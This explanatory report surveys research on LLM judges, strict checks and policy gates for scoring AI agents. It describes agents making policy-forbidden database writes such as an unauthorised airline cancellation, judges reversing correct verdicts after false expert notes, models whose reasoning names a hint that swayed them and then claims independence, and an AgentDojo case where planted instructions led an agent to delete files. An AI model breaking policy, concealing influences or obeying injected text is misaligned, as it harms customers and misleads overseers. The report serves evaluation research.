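Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges strongly preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. Length had no consistent effect. Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models preferred padded answers, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred concise ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral.

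### A judge's own outputs and beliefs

Judges also favour their own outputs, even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used tasks where a program could check each requirement, including IFEval's word counts and ban on commas. When an output failed a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to mark the requirement as met if the output was their own. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

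*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than other judges ranked the same answers. This comparison accounts for the possibility that a judge ranks its own answer first because that answer is best. Hiding the models' names did not remove the bias, which was about 8% smaller when the names were revealed. The judges may respond to familiar content or style, which remains visible without a name.

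A supplied reference should limit how much a judge's own opinions matter, and in ordinary use it often does. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports that a hand check of 30 Gemini 2.5 Flash verdicts found one mistake, in which the judge ignored the reference and accepted an answer to a different reading of the question.

LLM judges make more errors when the reference answer contradicts what they learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones, then gave 13 judges one answer that matched the new reference and one that matched the old. A judge that followed its instructions would accept the first and reject the second. When the false reference was a random answer of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Accuracy fell especially sharply on answers that matched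 the new reference, so the judges often rejected answers they should have accepted.

When Lee and colleagues instead chose a replacement that matched the judge's own belief, the drop almost disappeared. The drop was larger for well-known people and long-established facts, which models have learned more about. The judges could compare an answer with the reference, but they disregarded the result when the reference contradicted their own beliefs.

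GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any of these tests, so the weakness isn't universal. *Task Matters* (2025) suggests that the problem could grow in stronger models, but this is an inference from how GPT-5.2 handled conflicts between a text and its own knowledge in other tasks.

Overriding the reference can help when a benchmark answer is wrong, since the judge may then reach the correct verdict by accident. But if the prompt contains a local rule, such as a shop's policy of allowing returns for 90 days, the judge has to apply it even though 30 days is more common. Lee and colleagues tested only factual questions, so their results don't show how often judges would fail on a policy like this.

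### Judges that gather their own evidence

A judge that can query the database doesn't have to rely on its beliefs about what the agent did. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this access makes a judge resistant to suggestion. The four judges in the study could read the agent's full transcript, run code, inspect files and query databases. The tasks came from five datasets whose software checks supplied the correct verdicts.

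Each judge first reviewed a piece of work three times, and the majority verdict counted. It then reviewed the same work three more times with an added statement claiming that a domain expert had examined the work and reached the opposite conclusion. In the worst combination of judge and dataset, 40% of the correct verdicts became wrong.

In one case, an agent moved 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and gave a score of 0.99. After seeing the false note from an expert, it confirmed the same 200 rows but deferred to the expert and failed the work with a score of 0.70. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work changed about one in ten correct verdicts.

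Brown and colleagues had three language models compare the runs with and without the note and classify each harmful change:

- In over-trust, the judge investigated as before and reached the right conclusion, then reversed it to agree with the note.
- In hallucination, it invented evidence or a requirement that supported the note.
- In under-investigation, it searched less and stopped at the first sign that the note was right.

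Over-trust accounted for 67% of the harmful changes for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Claude Opus. The two open-weight judges, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, had a more even mix. For the Claude judges, longer investigations were associated with more harmful changes. That may be because difficult cases take longer and are easier to overturn, but it suggests that telling such a judge to investigate more won't be enough.

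A note stating that a fault was present had far more effect than one asking the judge to check for it, and "definitely" had more effect than "might". Notes from a domain expert were the most persuasive. Those from an earlier LLM judge were the least persuasive but still had a substantial effect. When one check passes a case to another, it is therefore safer to include a question about a possible fault than a verdict.

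Brown and colleagues also tested four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The note always contradicted the judge's original verdict, so it sometimes corrected a wrong one. The table shows how each remedy affected both these corrections and the changes from a right verdict to a wrong one.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts made wrong | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| A line telling the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
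| Written guidance based on the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| A checklist that demands specific evidence for a pass | 16% | 19% |
| A second review of every "fail" verdict | 16% | 29% |

The single line worked best, but it also removed more than half of the corrections. This loss is smaller than it looks, because only about a third of the corrections came from better investigation. In most of the rest, the judge deferred and happened to be right. The line and the written guidance may also do worse in practice, since Brown and colleagues wrote both knowing what kind of note the judge would see.

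### Do judges lean towards accepting?

This research is often summarized as showing that LLM judges are too lenient. Some of the evidence supports this: judges pass answers that meet only part of the requirements, and they tend to pass their own failed outputs. WebArena's judge passed a wrong sum, and some judges accept answers with no content.

JudgeBiasBench is weaker support than it seems. It makes the worse answer more attractive by design, so every successful manipulation favours a worse answer. The same bias toward length or formatting would also lead a judge to mark down a correct answer that is short and plain.

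There is also plenty of evidence that judges can be too strict. GPT-5.4 added conditions to coding rubrics, and judges rejected answers that matched a reference they treated as wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that when a judge first answers the question itself and is confident in a wrong answer, it penalises correct ones. In the study of tool-using judges, false notes claiming failure did more damage than false notes claiming success on four of the five datasets. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, where transcripts often include passing tests, which may make a judge less likely to accept a false claim of failure.

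Comparing a judge's rates of false rejection and false acceptance shows whether it leans strict or lenient. Raw error counts can mislead because they also depend on how many requirements are satisfied and how many are not. The coding part of the benchmark by Peng and colleagues has 698 satisfied requirements and 145 unsatisfied ones. A judge that errs on 10% of each would make about 70 false rejections and 15 false acceptances, and would look strict. On the reports, with 631 satisfied and 984 unsatisfied, the same judge would make about 63 false rejections and 98 false acceptances, and would look lenient.

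The instructions can shift those rates, and the effect differs by model. Peng and colleagues tried a stricter prompt that told judges to fail anything implicit, ambiguous or partial. On coding, it raised balanced accuracy by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 8.5 for GPT-OSS-120B, but lowered it by 9.2 for Kimi K2.6. This is probably because the first two had been too lenient and Kimi hadn't, although balanced accuracy alone can't confirm it.

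The direction of a judge's errors depends on the model, the task, the prompt, whose output is being judged, and the judge's existing assumptions or information about the case, so leniency is a poor default assumption. A team that relies on a judge has to label a sample of its own agents' work, including enough failures to estimate the rate of false acceptance.

### Remedies with measured effects

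Soumik compared several ways of prompting a judge to choose between two answers, using 400 comparisons that people had already made. The most successful method asked the judge to reason step by step and score the answers on five criteria, then repeated the request with the answers in the opposite order and recorded a tie if the two verdicts differed. This raised agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, and by 7.5 points to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were too small to distinguish from chance.

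Training can make a judge less sensitive to irrelevant features. Zhou and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on examples in which the worse answer had been given one of the twelve biasing features. Its bias sensitivity rate fell from 26.9% to 10.8%, compared with 20.7% after the same training without those examples. However, adding the examples also lowered its scores on four general tests of judging by between 0.7 and 3.7 points. The training covered the same twelve biases as the test, so the result doesn't show whether the judge would be less sensitive to a new one.

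Feuer and colleagues measure how much a judge's numerical scores move when irrelevant features change, then pull the scores towards a central value and add random noise. This guarantees that the measured bias will rarely shift the scores by more than a chosen amount. The adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the originals. The guarantee covers one fixed batch of outputs and biases no larger than those measured. The method limits how much bias can affect a ranking, but it can't correct wrong verdicts.

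Pombal and colleagues found that combining several judges reduced self-preference but did not remove it. Lee and colleagues found that instructing GPT-4o more directly to follow the reference cut its loss of accuracy on one set of questions from 37.3 to 22.5 points. Asking it to reason step by step helped when the false reference was plausible, but on science questions with a random false reference, the loss grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points.

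One of the simplest ways to make an LLM judge more accurate is to ask it about one requirement at a time. Developers often put several requirements in one call to save money, and on research reports this usually reduced accuracy only slightly. On the long coding transcripts, however, every model that Peng and colleagues tested did worse once a call contained four or five requirements, often by more than 10 points, and Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with only two.

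## How far apart are the verdicts when both methods score the same behaviour?

Researchers usually measure strict checks and LLM judges on different outputs, so a gap between their error rates may only mean that one set was harder to check. A few studies apply both methods to the same answers, conversations or reasoning.

### Short maths answers

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the errors of both methods on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The LLM judge rejected more correct answers than the rule-based checker, even though an LLM judge can recognise that 12/36 equals 1/3. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, the rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the LLM judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

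The strict check accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the judge. If a model solved 80 of 100 problems, the strict check would accept about 72 correct answers and no wrong ones, while the judge would accept 67 correct answers and about 7 wrong ones.

Results differ for other checkers. In *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), people checked 400 answers from four open-source models. An LLM judge recognised more of the correct answers than a rule did, at slightly lower precision. But the rule took the last number in each response as the answer, so the judge was compared with a weaker baseline. Gupta and Joshi also list a maths scoring model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Researchers made those wrong answers by corrupting text, which may have made them easier to spot than a model's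 own mistakes.

### Four evaluators and a forbidden cancellation

Agents that serve customers are harder to score, because sometimes the right outcome is a refusal. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, studied this on the airline and retail tasks of tau2-bench, the successor to TAU-bench. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, each attempted 90 tasks three times under four safety settings, which produced 2,160 conversations. Four automatic evaluators scored every conversation:

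- End-state scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with the benchmark's reference.
- The LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the customer's situation and the transcript, including the tool calls. It has no reference and no copy of the company's policy.
- The policy judge is the same model with the same prompt, plus the full policy.
- The one-bit rule, which Im calls the boundary evaluator, compares whether the task calls for a write (a change to the database) with whether the agent made one. It uses no model.

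Im follows one conversation through the study. A customer asks the airline's agent to cancel a reservation, and the agent cancels it even though the policy doesn't allow it. End-state scoring fails the conversation because the final database differs from the reference. The LLM judge passes the conversation, which is polite and ends smoothly. The one-bit rule fails it and identifies the fault as a write when the task called for none.

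To find out which verdicts were right, two people independently labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any evaluator's verdict. They judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. They confirmed 11 forbidden writes like the cancellation. The LLM judge and the policy judge passed all 11, while end-state scoring and the one-bit rule failed all 11.

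The software had shortened long transcripts before giving them to the judges, so Im repeated the test with full transcripts. The judge still passed 10 of the 11, and the policy judge passed all 11.

The one-bit rule's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Im counted a write as forbidden only if the annotators judged the decision wrong and the task didn't call for the write. The rule tests exactly that second condition, so it could not have missed any of the 11. The judges' errors still count, because they passed 11 actions that people had confirmed were wrong.

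### Reliability and validity

Im asked the judge for every verdict twice, and the two verdicts agreed 98.2% of the time. But the judge agreed with end-state scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. Random variation in the judge's verdicts can't explain that much disagreement, so asking it again won't resolve it. The judge is reliable, since it nearly always gives the same result under the same conditions, but this doesn't show that it is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure.

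Both agreement figures are less impressive when compared with what a careless judge would achieve. The LLM judge passed about 96% of the conversations and end-state scoring passed 53.4%. A judge that passed everything would therefore have agreed with end-state scoring 53.4% of the time, only 2.8 percentage points less than the LLM judge did. The 98.2% agreement should be compared with about 90%, which is how often two unrelated verdicts would agree if each passed about 95% of conversations.

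In nearly all the disagreements, the judge was more lenient than end-state scoring. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that end-state scoring failed, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 that end-state scoring passed.

End-state scoring makes mistakes too, so the human labels are a better test of validity. The table's first three columns show how often each evaluator agreed with the annotators, weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations. The last two columns show Im's error figures for the first question, converted to shares of the wrongly and correctly handled requests.

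| Evaluator | Agreement on the request | Agreement on the policy | Agreement on the write | Wrong handling passed | Correct handling failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-state scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% | 16% | 20% |
| One-bit rule | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% | 50% | 3% |
| LLM judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% | 92% | 3% |
| Policy judge | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% | 88% | 0% |
| Passing everything | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% | 100% | 0% |

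The two strict evaluators are perfectly consistent, but their verdicts have limited validity. The one-bit rule passed half of the wrongly handled requests. End-state scoring rejected one in five of the requests that the annotators considered correctly handled, perhaps because the reference sometimes records only one of several acceptable results.

On the policy question, no evaluator did better than passing every conversation would have. Part of the problem is the question itself, since the two annotators at first agreed on only 65.0% of conversations. They met to settle the criterion, then relabelled everything and agreed on 74.2%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, stayed at about 0.31 because both annotators were now answering "compliant" more often. When people who have read the same policy disagree this much, an evaluator's low agreement with the final labels is weak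 evidence against the evaluator, and Im declines to rank the evaluators on this question.

### What the one-bit rule misses

The annotators judged the decision about the database wrong in 53 of the 120 conversations. The one-bit rule caught 24 of these: the 11 forbidden writes, and 13 cases in which the agent should have made a write but never did. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task called for a write and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. For example, a refund of 400 dollars instead of 40 would pass this rule. End-state scoring caught 40 of the 53, while GPT-4.1 mini caught between 6 and 9, depending on whether it had the policy and the full transcript.

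The rule also needs one part of the benchmark's answer key, which is whether a write is expected. Im suggests that a company could specify this for each type of request. That is easy for a question about opening hours, which never calls for a write. But the airline's policy allows some cancellations and forbids others, depending on conditions such as the fare and the timing. To determine whether a particular cancellation is expected, the company would have to encode those conditions in software, which would require much more than a one-bit rule.

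End-state scoring can also miss policy violations. Im cites another study of the airline tasks, in which 8% to 17% of the agents' writes violated the policy even though the final database matched the reference. For example, an agent might skip a required check on a customer who happens to qualify. The database looks the same either way, so only reviewing the agent's steps would catch the violation.

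### Stronger judges and the policy document

GPT-4.1 mini is a small model, so Im gave the 120 labelled conversations to two stronger ones. The annotators had answered "yes" to all three questions for 55 of the conversations. The table shows how many of those 55 each evaluator wrongly failed and how many forbidden writes it wrongly passed. All the judges saw full transcripts.

| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
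|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| One-bit rule | 0 | 2 |
| End-state scoring | 0 | 9 |

Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol was the best judge. It agreed with the annotators on 73.7% of requests, compared with 76.6% for the one-bit rule, a difference too small to be conclusive in this sample. It made about as many false rejections as false acceptances. With the policy, it became far too strict, catching every forbidden write but failing 73% of the fully correct conversations. The policy made almost no difference to the weaker models.

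The annotators' criterion may explain some of this strictness. They judged compliance by the final state, so they counted a conversation as compliant if the agent had corrected its own mistake. A judge that applies a long policy literally could fail the same conversation for the original mistake.

Giving a judge the relevant document helps more in other settings. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three judges on whether statements agreed with a source text. The judges' balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% without the source, only slightly better than guessing, and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. The cheapest judge with the source did much better than any judge without it, although the prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. In one example, an assistant told a user that its sources didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that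 saw only this answer found no error in three attempts. When it also saw the sources, it found the price range that the assistant had missed.

The difference probably comes from how much work a judge still has to do once the document is in the prompt. It can catch the mistake about the house just by finding a passage that contradicts the answer. To catch the forbidden cancellation, it has to find the conditions that apply, check the transcript for evidence of each one and work out what the agent should have done.

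Im's sample is too small to give precise rates. If a judge passes 6 of 11 forbidden writes, its true rate could be from about 28% to 79%, and the uncertainty is greater if several of the 11 come from the same task. The two annotators were Im and a colleague at the same company. They settled 80 of the 360 labels by discussion, but the main results also hold on the labels where they had agreed independently. All the judges came from OpenAI, so judges from other developers may behave differently.

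### Gates that rejected valid requests

The four safety settings in Im's study tested whether gates could prevent forbidden writes. In the first, which had no gate, agents made forbidden writes in 60 of 540 conversations (11.1%). Nearly all of these were in airline tasks, where the rate was 19.3%, compared with 0.8% in retail tasks. The airline's policy has many conditions that require a refusal, and its tasks tempt agents to ignore them.

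The other settings used GPT-4.1 mini to check each write against the policy before it took effect:

- With verification, the software recorded the model's objection but let the write go ahead.
- With correction, the agent received the objection and could try again twice. If the model still objected, the last attempt went ahead.
- With safe termination, the software blocked the write if the model still objected, and ended the conversation.

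Im compared the last setting with no gates and found no statistically significant reduction in forbidden writes. The most encouraging result was for GPT-4.1 mini on airline tasks, where the agent made a forbidden write only without the gates in 11 pairs of matching runs and only with them in 4 pairs, a difference that chance could explain. For GPT-4.1 on retail tasks, the gates seemed to do harm. They turned 17 runs that the one-bit rule had passed into failures and 4 failures into passes, but this difference was also not significant after Im corrected for the number of tests.

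Im traced two of the retail failures to the evidence the checking model received. To keep the input short, the software gave the model only the last 20 messages and cut each one after 800 characters. If the result was still longer than 6,000 characters, it kept only the last 8 messages.

In the first conversation, a customer made a legitimate request to change an order. The database listed the order as pending, as the policy required, but this appeared at character 950 of a 1,304-character record. The model repeatedly flagged the status as unconfirmed in the conversation, and the software eventually blocked the write. In the second, the customer had already proved their identity when several long records pushed the input over the limit, and the software dropped the early messages. The model then flagged the agent for not authenticating the customer, and the agent stopped trying after three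 rejections.

The model's objections were accurate for the text it received, but a fixed length limit had already removed the evidence. This affected the retail tasks more because their records were longer: 59.4% of them exceeded 800 characters, compared with 27.5% of the airline records. Im did not fix the gates and rerun them, so it is unclear how much of their poor result came from this fault. A gate could avoid it by reading the order's status and the customer's authentication directly from the database.

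The LLM judge passed both conversations, even though neither customer got what they had validly asked for. A company that relied on this judge would have missed both its agent's forbidden writes and its gates' false rejections.

### AgentRewardBench and the missing successes

The results in *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) seem to favour judges. Experts labelled 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks, including WebArena, as successes or failures. The benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%, so they failed 44% of the runs that the experts considered successful. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. When an agent named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, the rule rejected the answer because it wasn't exactly "Acadia National Park".

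The 12 LLM judges recognised more of the successes, with recall between 71.5% and 89.8%, but none reached a precision of 70%. They often accepted the agent's own account. In one task, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the shopping cart and stopped, but the judge concluded that the agent had bought it.

The table compares these results with the equivalent figures for correct handling of requests in Im's study.

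| Study | Evaluator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | Benchmarks' rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| Lù and colleagues | GPT-4o judge | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Im | End-state scoring | 87% | 80% |
| Im | GPT-4.1 mini judge | 58% | 97% |

The agents' success rates differ between the studies, so small differences in precision mean little. But the judges were too lenient in both studies, and the strict checks had similar precision. The main difference is in the strict checks' recall. End-state scoring on tau2-bench mostly compares database entries, which have fixed fields, while the web benchmarks' rules often compare text that an agent can phrase in many ways. Ishmam and Marino's results on tasks with short answers suggest that a strict check on the web doesn't have to miss this many successes.

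The studies also define success differently. Lù and colleagues' experts asked whether the agent had achieved the user's goal, and no company policy could forbid that goal. They recorded harmful extra actions separately, as side effects, which the judges were bad at identifying. When GPT-4o mini reported a side effect, it was right only about 7% of the time.

Both automatic methods could rank agents in the wrong order. On WebArena, the experts counted 42.3% of the GPT-4o agent's runs and 33.3% of the Qwen2.5-VL agent's runs as successes. The rules gave lower rates, 25.6% and 29.5%, and the GPT-4o judge gave higher ones, 50.0% and 52.6%. Both methods ranked the Qwen2.5-VL agent first.

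Some of the experts' labels may be too generous. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 runs labelled as successes and judged 8 to be failures. In one of the 8, the agent was supposed to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot. The 30 runs came from a selected group, so the same share may not apply to the whole benchmark. If it did, and the rules had rejected every mislabelled run, the rules' true recall would be about 76% instead of 55.9%.

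Newer judges make different mistakes on these runs. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), recent LLM judges had a precision of 77% to 89% and a recall of 35% to 65%, so they missed roughly as many successes as the rules had. The paper also tested models that give each run a score, which developers compare with a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, Kev-4B had a precision of 65.3% and a recall of 88.0%, much like the lenient judges of 2025. Jev 1.14 had a precision of 87.5% and a recall of 53.3%, much like the rules. Moving the threshold would trade one kind of error for the other, so developers can make a semantic check as conservative as a strict one.

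### Keywords and a judge on the same reasoning

Some oversight examines the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, in the hope that it shows what influenced the model. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how much the result depends on the method of reading it. Twelve open-weight models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the hint led the model to switch to that answer. Young then used three methods to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint:

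- A list of 38 keyword patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of cases.
- A cascade used the same patterns first, then sent the cases without a match to a panel of three language models. It found an acknowledgment in 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, an LLM judge, had to decide whether the model had treated the hint as a reason for its answer. It said yes in 69.7%.

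The keywords and the judge differ by less than 5 points overall, but the cascade and the judge disagreed on 26.9% of individual cases. The gap between the cascade and the judge also depended heavily on the kind of hint.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the cascade | Acknowledged, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| An authority's suggestion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
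| Data attached to the question | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Improperly obtained information | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| The grading program | 80.6% | 77.7% |

Young also gives rates for the keywords alone on each kind of hint, including 96.8% for an authority's suggestion. The average of those rates, weighted by the number of cases, is about 82%, but the overall rate reported for the same keywords is 74.4%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the cascade is the safer comparison.

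The largest gap comes from reasoning that mentions a hint and then sets it aside. For example, a model writes that a professor suggested B, that it has analysed the chemistry carefully, and that it also arrived at B. Keyword matching counts the mention as an acknowledgment. The judge does not, because it finds no sign that the model relied on the professor. When the hint was an authority's suggestion, keyword matching alone counted an acknowledgment in 883 cases, and the judge alone did so in 2.

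When data was attached, the judge was often more generous than the keyword patterns. For example, one model wrote that an answer seemed consistent with the "expected format". The judge counted this as a reference to the hidden data, but none of the keyword patterns matched it.

Young considers both readings defensible and has no human labels to decide between them. The better method depends on what the overseer wants to know. A monitor that only has to alert a person to possible influence can rely on the mention of the hint. A researcher who wants to know whether the model's explanation is honest should not give it credit for naming a hint that it then dismisses. In all of these cases, the model had answered differently without the hint, so a claim to have reached the hinted answer independently is doubtful.

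The choice of method can also change how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models under the cascade (98.9%) and seventh under the judge (68.3%). For DeepSeek-R1, the cascade gave 94.8% and the judge 74.8%, while an earlier study with a different prompt and model version had reported 39%. The result also depends on which part of the output is examined. In the companion study *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used keywords and found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their private reasoning but in only about 28.6% of the answers that users would see.

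Kumar and colleagues had a similar problem when they scored the judges themselves. People had marked the faulty passages in a set of texts, and the researchers had to decide whether each of a judge's complaints referred to one of those passages. Their strict method checked whether the judge's quotation overlapped a marked passage, and their semantic method used a small model to decide. The two methods gave different results, so they reported both and gave priority to experiments that needed neither method.

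## Can an exact check contain a hidden interpretation?

A strict gate applies its rule the same way every time, but companies write their policies in ordinary language. Before the gate can run, someone has to translate the policy into conditions, decide how the software will get the facts needed to test them, and choose which records the rule can use. Each step can change what the policy means, and the gate will then enforce the changed version exactly.

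The airline policy in tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Im used, contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." One gate built from this sentence refuses changes that the policy allows, even though the rule seems ideal for a strict check because the cabin is a field in the booking record.

### Translating the sentence

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a policy document into a gate. People first write conditions that software can test, 34 for three tau2-bench domains. A small open-weight language model, gemma-4-26B, then reads each clause of the policy and picks a condition and the tools it applies to. It does this five times, and the compiler uses the majority choices to build a gate that makes no model calls.

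For the basic-economy sentence, the model picked the condition `cabin_is_basic_economy` and attached it to the tool `update_reservation_flights`. But agents also use that tool to move a customer to a better cabin, and another clause allows this even for basic economy if the flights stay the same. The compiled rule treats any use of the tool as a modification, while the policy uses "modified" to mean changing the flights.

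The basic-economy rule passed the compiler's automatic checks because it does function. The checks confirmed that the condition was on the list, that the tool existed and took a reservation number, and that no other rule contradicted it. Such checks are good at catching rules that can't work, such as a candidate rule that blocked every tool until the customer had been authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate customers. They repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for retail. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate test, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could never function.

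To measure violations independently, the researchers used a second set of 16 hand-written airline rules, but its basic-economy rule contains the same mistake of covering every use of the tool. In conversations recorded without a gate, all 228 actions that the compiled rules refused also counted as violations under the hand-written set, including permitted upgrades.

An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, helped expose the error. It read the full policy and reviewed 43 airline calls that the gate would have refused in conversations that ended successfully. The basic-economy rule accounted for 15 of these refusals, and in all 15 the agent was changing only the cabin. The judge classified three of the 15 calls as permitted, and the researchers agreed. They also found a fourth wrong refusal, which the judge had upheld because its interpretation of the clause contained the same error as the rule. The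 judge upheld the other 11 refusals on grounds that the gate doesn't check, such as how the agent presented the price.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote their own basic-economy gate for the same airline. It blocked 18 writes, 3 of which are among the benchmark's reference actions. They tested it as a candidate but left it out of their main set of four gates.

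### Establishing the facts

A gate needs a booking's cabin class to apply a basic-economy rule. Reddy and colleagues' gates read it from the airline's database. NOMOS collects facts during the conversation from the fields of tool results and the customer's messages, and does not use the agent's own claims. If an agent writes that a basic-economy booking is business class, both designs still use the airline's record.

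Relying on records helps most when a customer gives false information. In one benchmark task, the customer does this to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the hand-written gates handled the task correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so at most once in 16 runs.

Some facts, such as whether a customer has confirmed a change, exist only in the conversation. The airline's policy requires the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. If the agent describes two changes and the customer answers "yes" once, NOMOS applies that confirmation only to the first change and blocks the second, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted one "yes" for everything the agent had announced.

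This choice has a large effect on the results. On NOMOS's reading, 66.3% of the unguarded agent's airline writes broke the policy. If one "yes" can cover several changes, the figure is 36.8%. The gate reduces violations on either reading, but in retail its effect on the share of conversations that succeeded without a violation depends on the reading. That share rose from 41.0% to 47.8% on NOMOS's reading, but only from 47.1% to 47.8% on the other, which could be chance. NOMOS also doesn't check whether the agent listed the details, because the researchers considered that impossible to test by rule.

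In *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), the gate requires a record that the customer approved the exact call. In a real deployment, the customer would create this record on a confirmation screen. In the experiments, a separate language model produced it from the dialogue, the proposed action and the tool results, and sometimes made mistakes, such as recording an approval without the customer's payment limit. The whole check was therefore semantic for any action that needed consent, even though its last step followed a fixed rule.

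Simple rules can be worse than a model at interpreting a conversation. Yu and colleagues also tested NOMOS on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an assistant reads. For some tools, the gate looked for verbs such as "update" and "pay" to decide whether the user had asked for a change. It refused a legitimate request to "add an event" because "add" wasn't one of those verbs. The gate also treated a number in the user's message as a reference to the file with that number. When a user wrote a numbered list, this let an agent follow an attacker's instructions and delete files 1 and 2.

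### Choosing the evidence

The basic-economy rule in NOMOS reads only one argument of the proposed call, the reservation number, which it uses to find the cabin. It doesn't compare the flights in the call with the flights already booked, so it can't tell a new route from a better seat. The first line below is the rule as compiled, and the second is closer to the policy:

- Block if the cabin is basic economy.
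- Block if the cabin is basic economy and the proposed flights differ from the booked ones.

A designer also has to decide what happens when evidence is missing. In NOMOS, a prohibition has no effect until the gate has the fact it depends on. If the agent never looked up the reservation, the basic-economy rule would let the change through. The hand-written gates avoid this problem by reading the database themselves, but if a gate's code crashes, the call goes ahead. LeanGuard blocks a call whenever evidence is missing or unreadable. That is safer, but in the tests a software fault in handling price precision caused it to block 72 calls. Im's gates similarly rejected valid requests after losing evidence to a length limit.

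Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, show how much the evidence matters when the rules stay the same. They wrote security rules in Answer Set Programming, a logic language in which software works out what follows from a list of facts and rules. They used these rules to decide whether an agent should have access to each of 16 tools. Eight were harmless, and the other eight were real tools altered to do things like steal data, with their original descriptions left unchanged.

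| Evidence available to the rules | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Harmless tools rejected (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 5 | 5 |
| Descriptions and system calls | 5 | 0 |
| The same, plus effects seen in test runs | 6 | 0 |
| The same, plus source code | 7 | 2 |

With descriptions alone, the rules rejected as many harmless tools as malicious ones. Source code exposed one more malicious tool but also showed that some harmless tools could do dangerous things. One of the two harmless tools rejected at this stage was an administrator's tool that could run commands and capture the screen. The rules could not account for the fact that these abilities were part of the tool's purpose.

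### Four gates and their results

The table compares the four designs. The studies used different agents, tasks and definitions of a violation, so the figures can't be used to rank the gates.

| Study | Who interprets the policy, and when | Violations prevented | Valid calls blocked | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Researchers, when they write each gate | 242 of 302 blocked writes were absent from the reference | The other 60 blocked writes were in the reference | 29.6% to 42.0% |
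| Yu and colleagues | People write the conditions and a model matches clauses to them, before deployment | Violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of airline writes, and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail | At least 4 of 43 reviewed airline refusals | Airline 39.2% to 47.6%, retail 52.4% to 50.2% |
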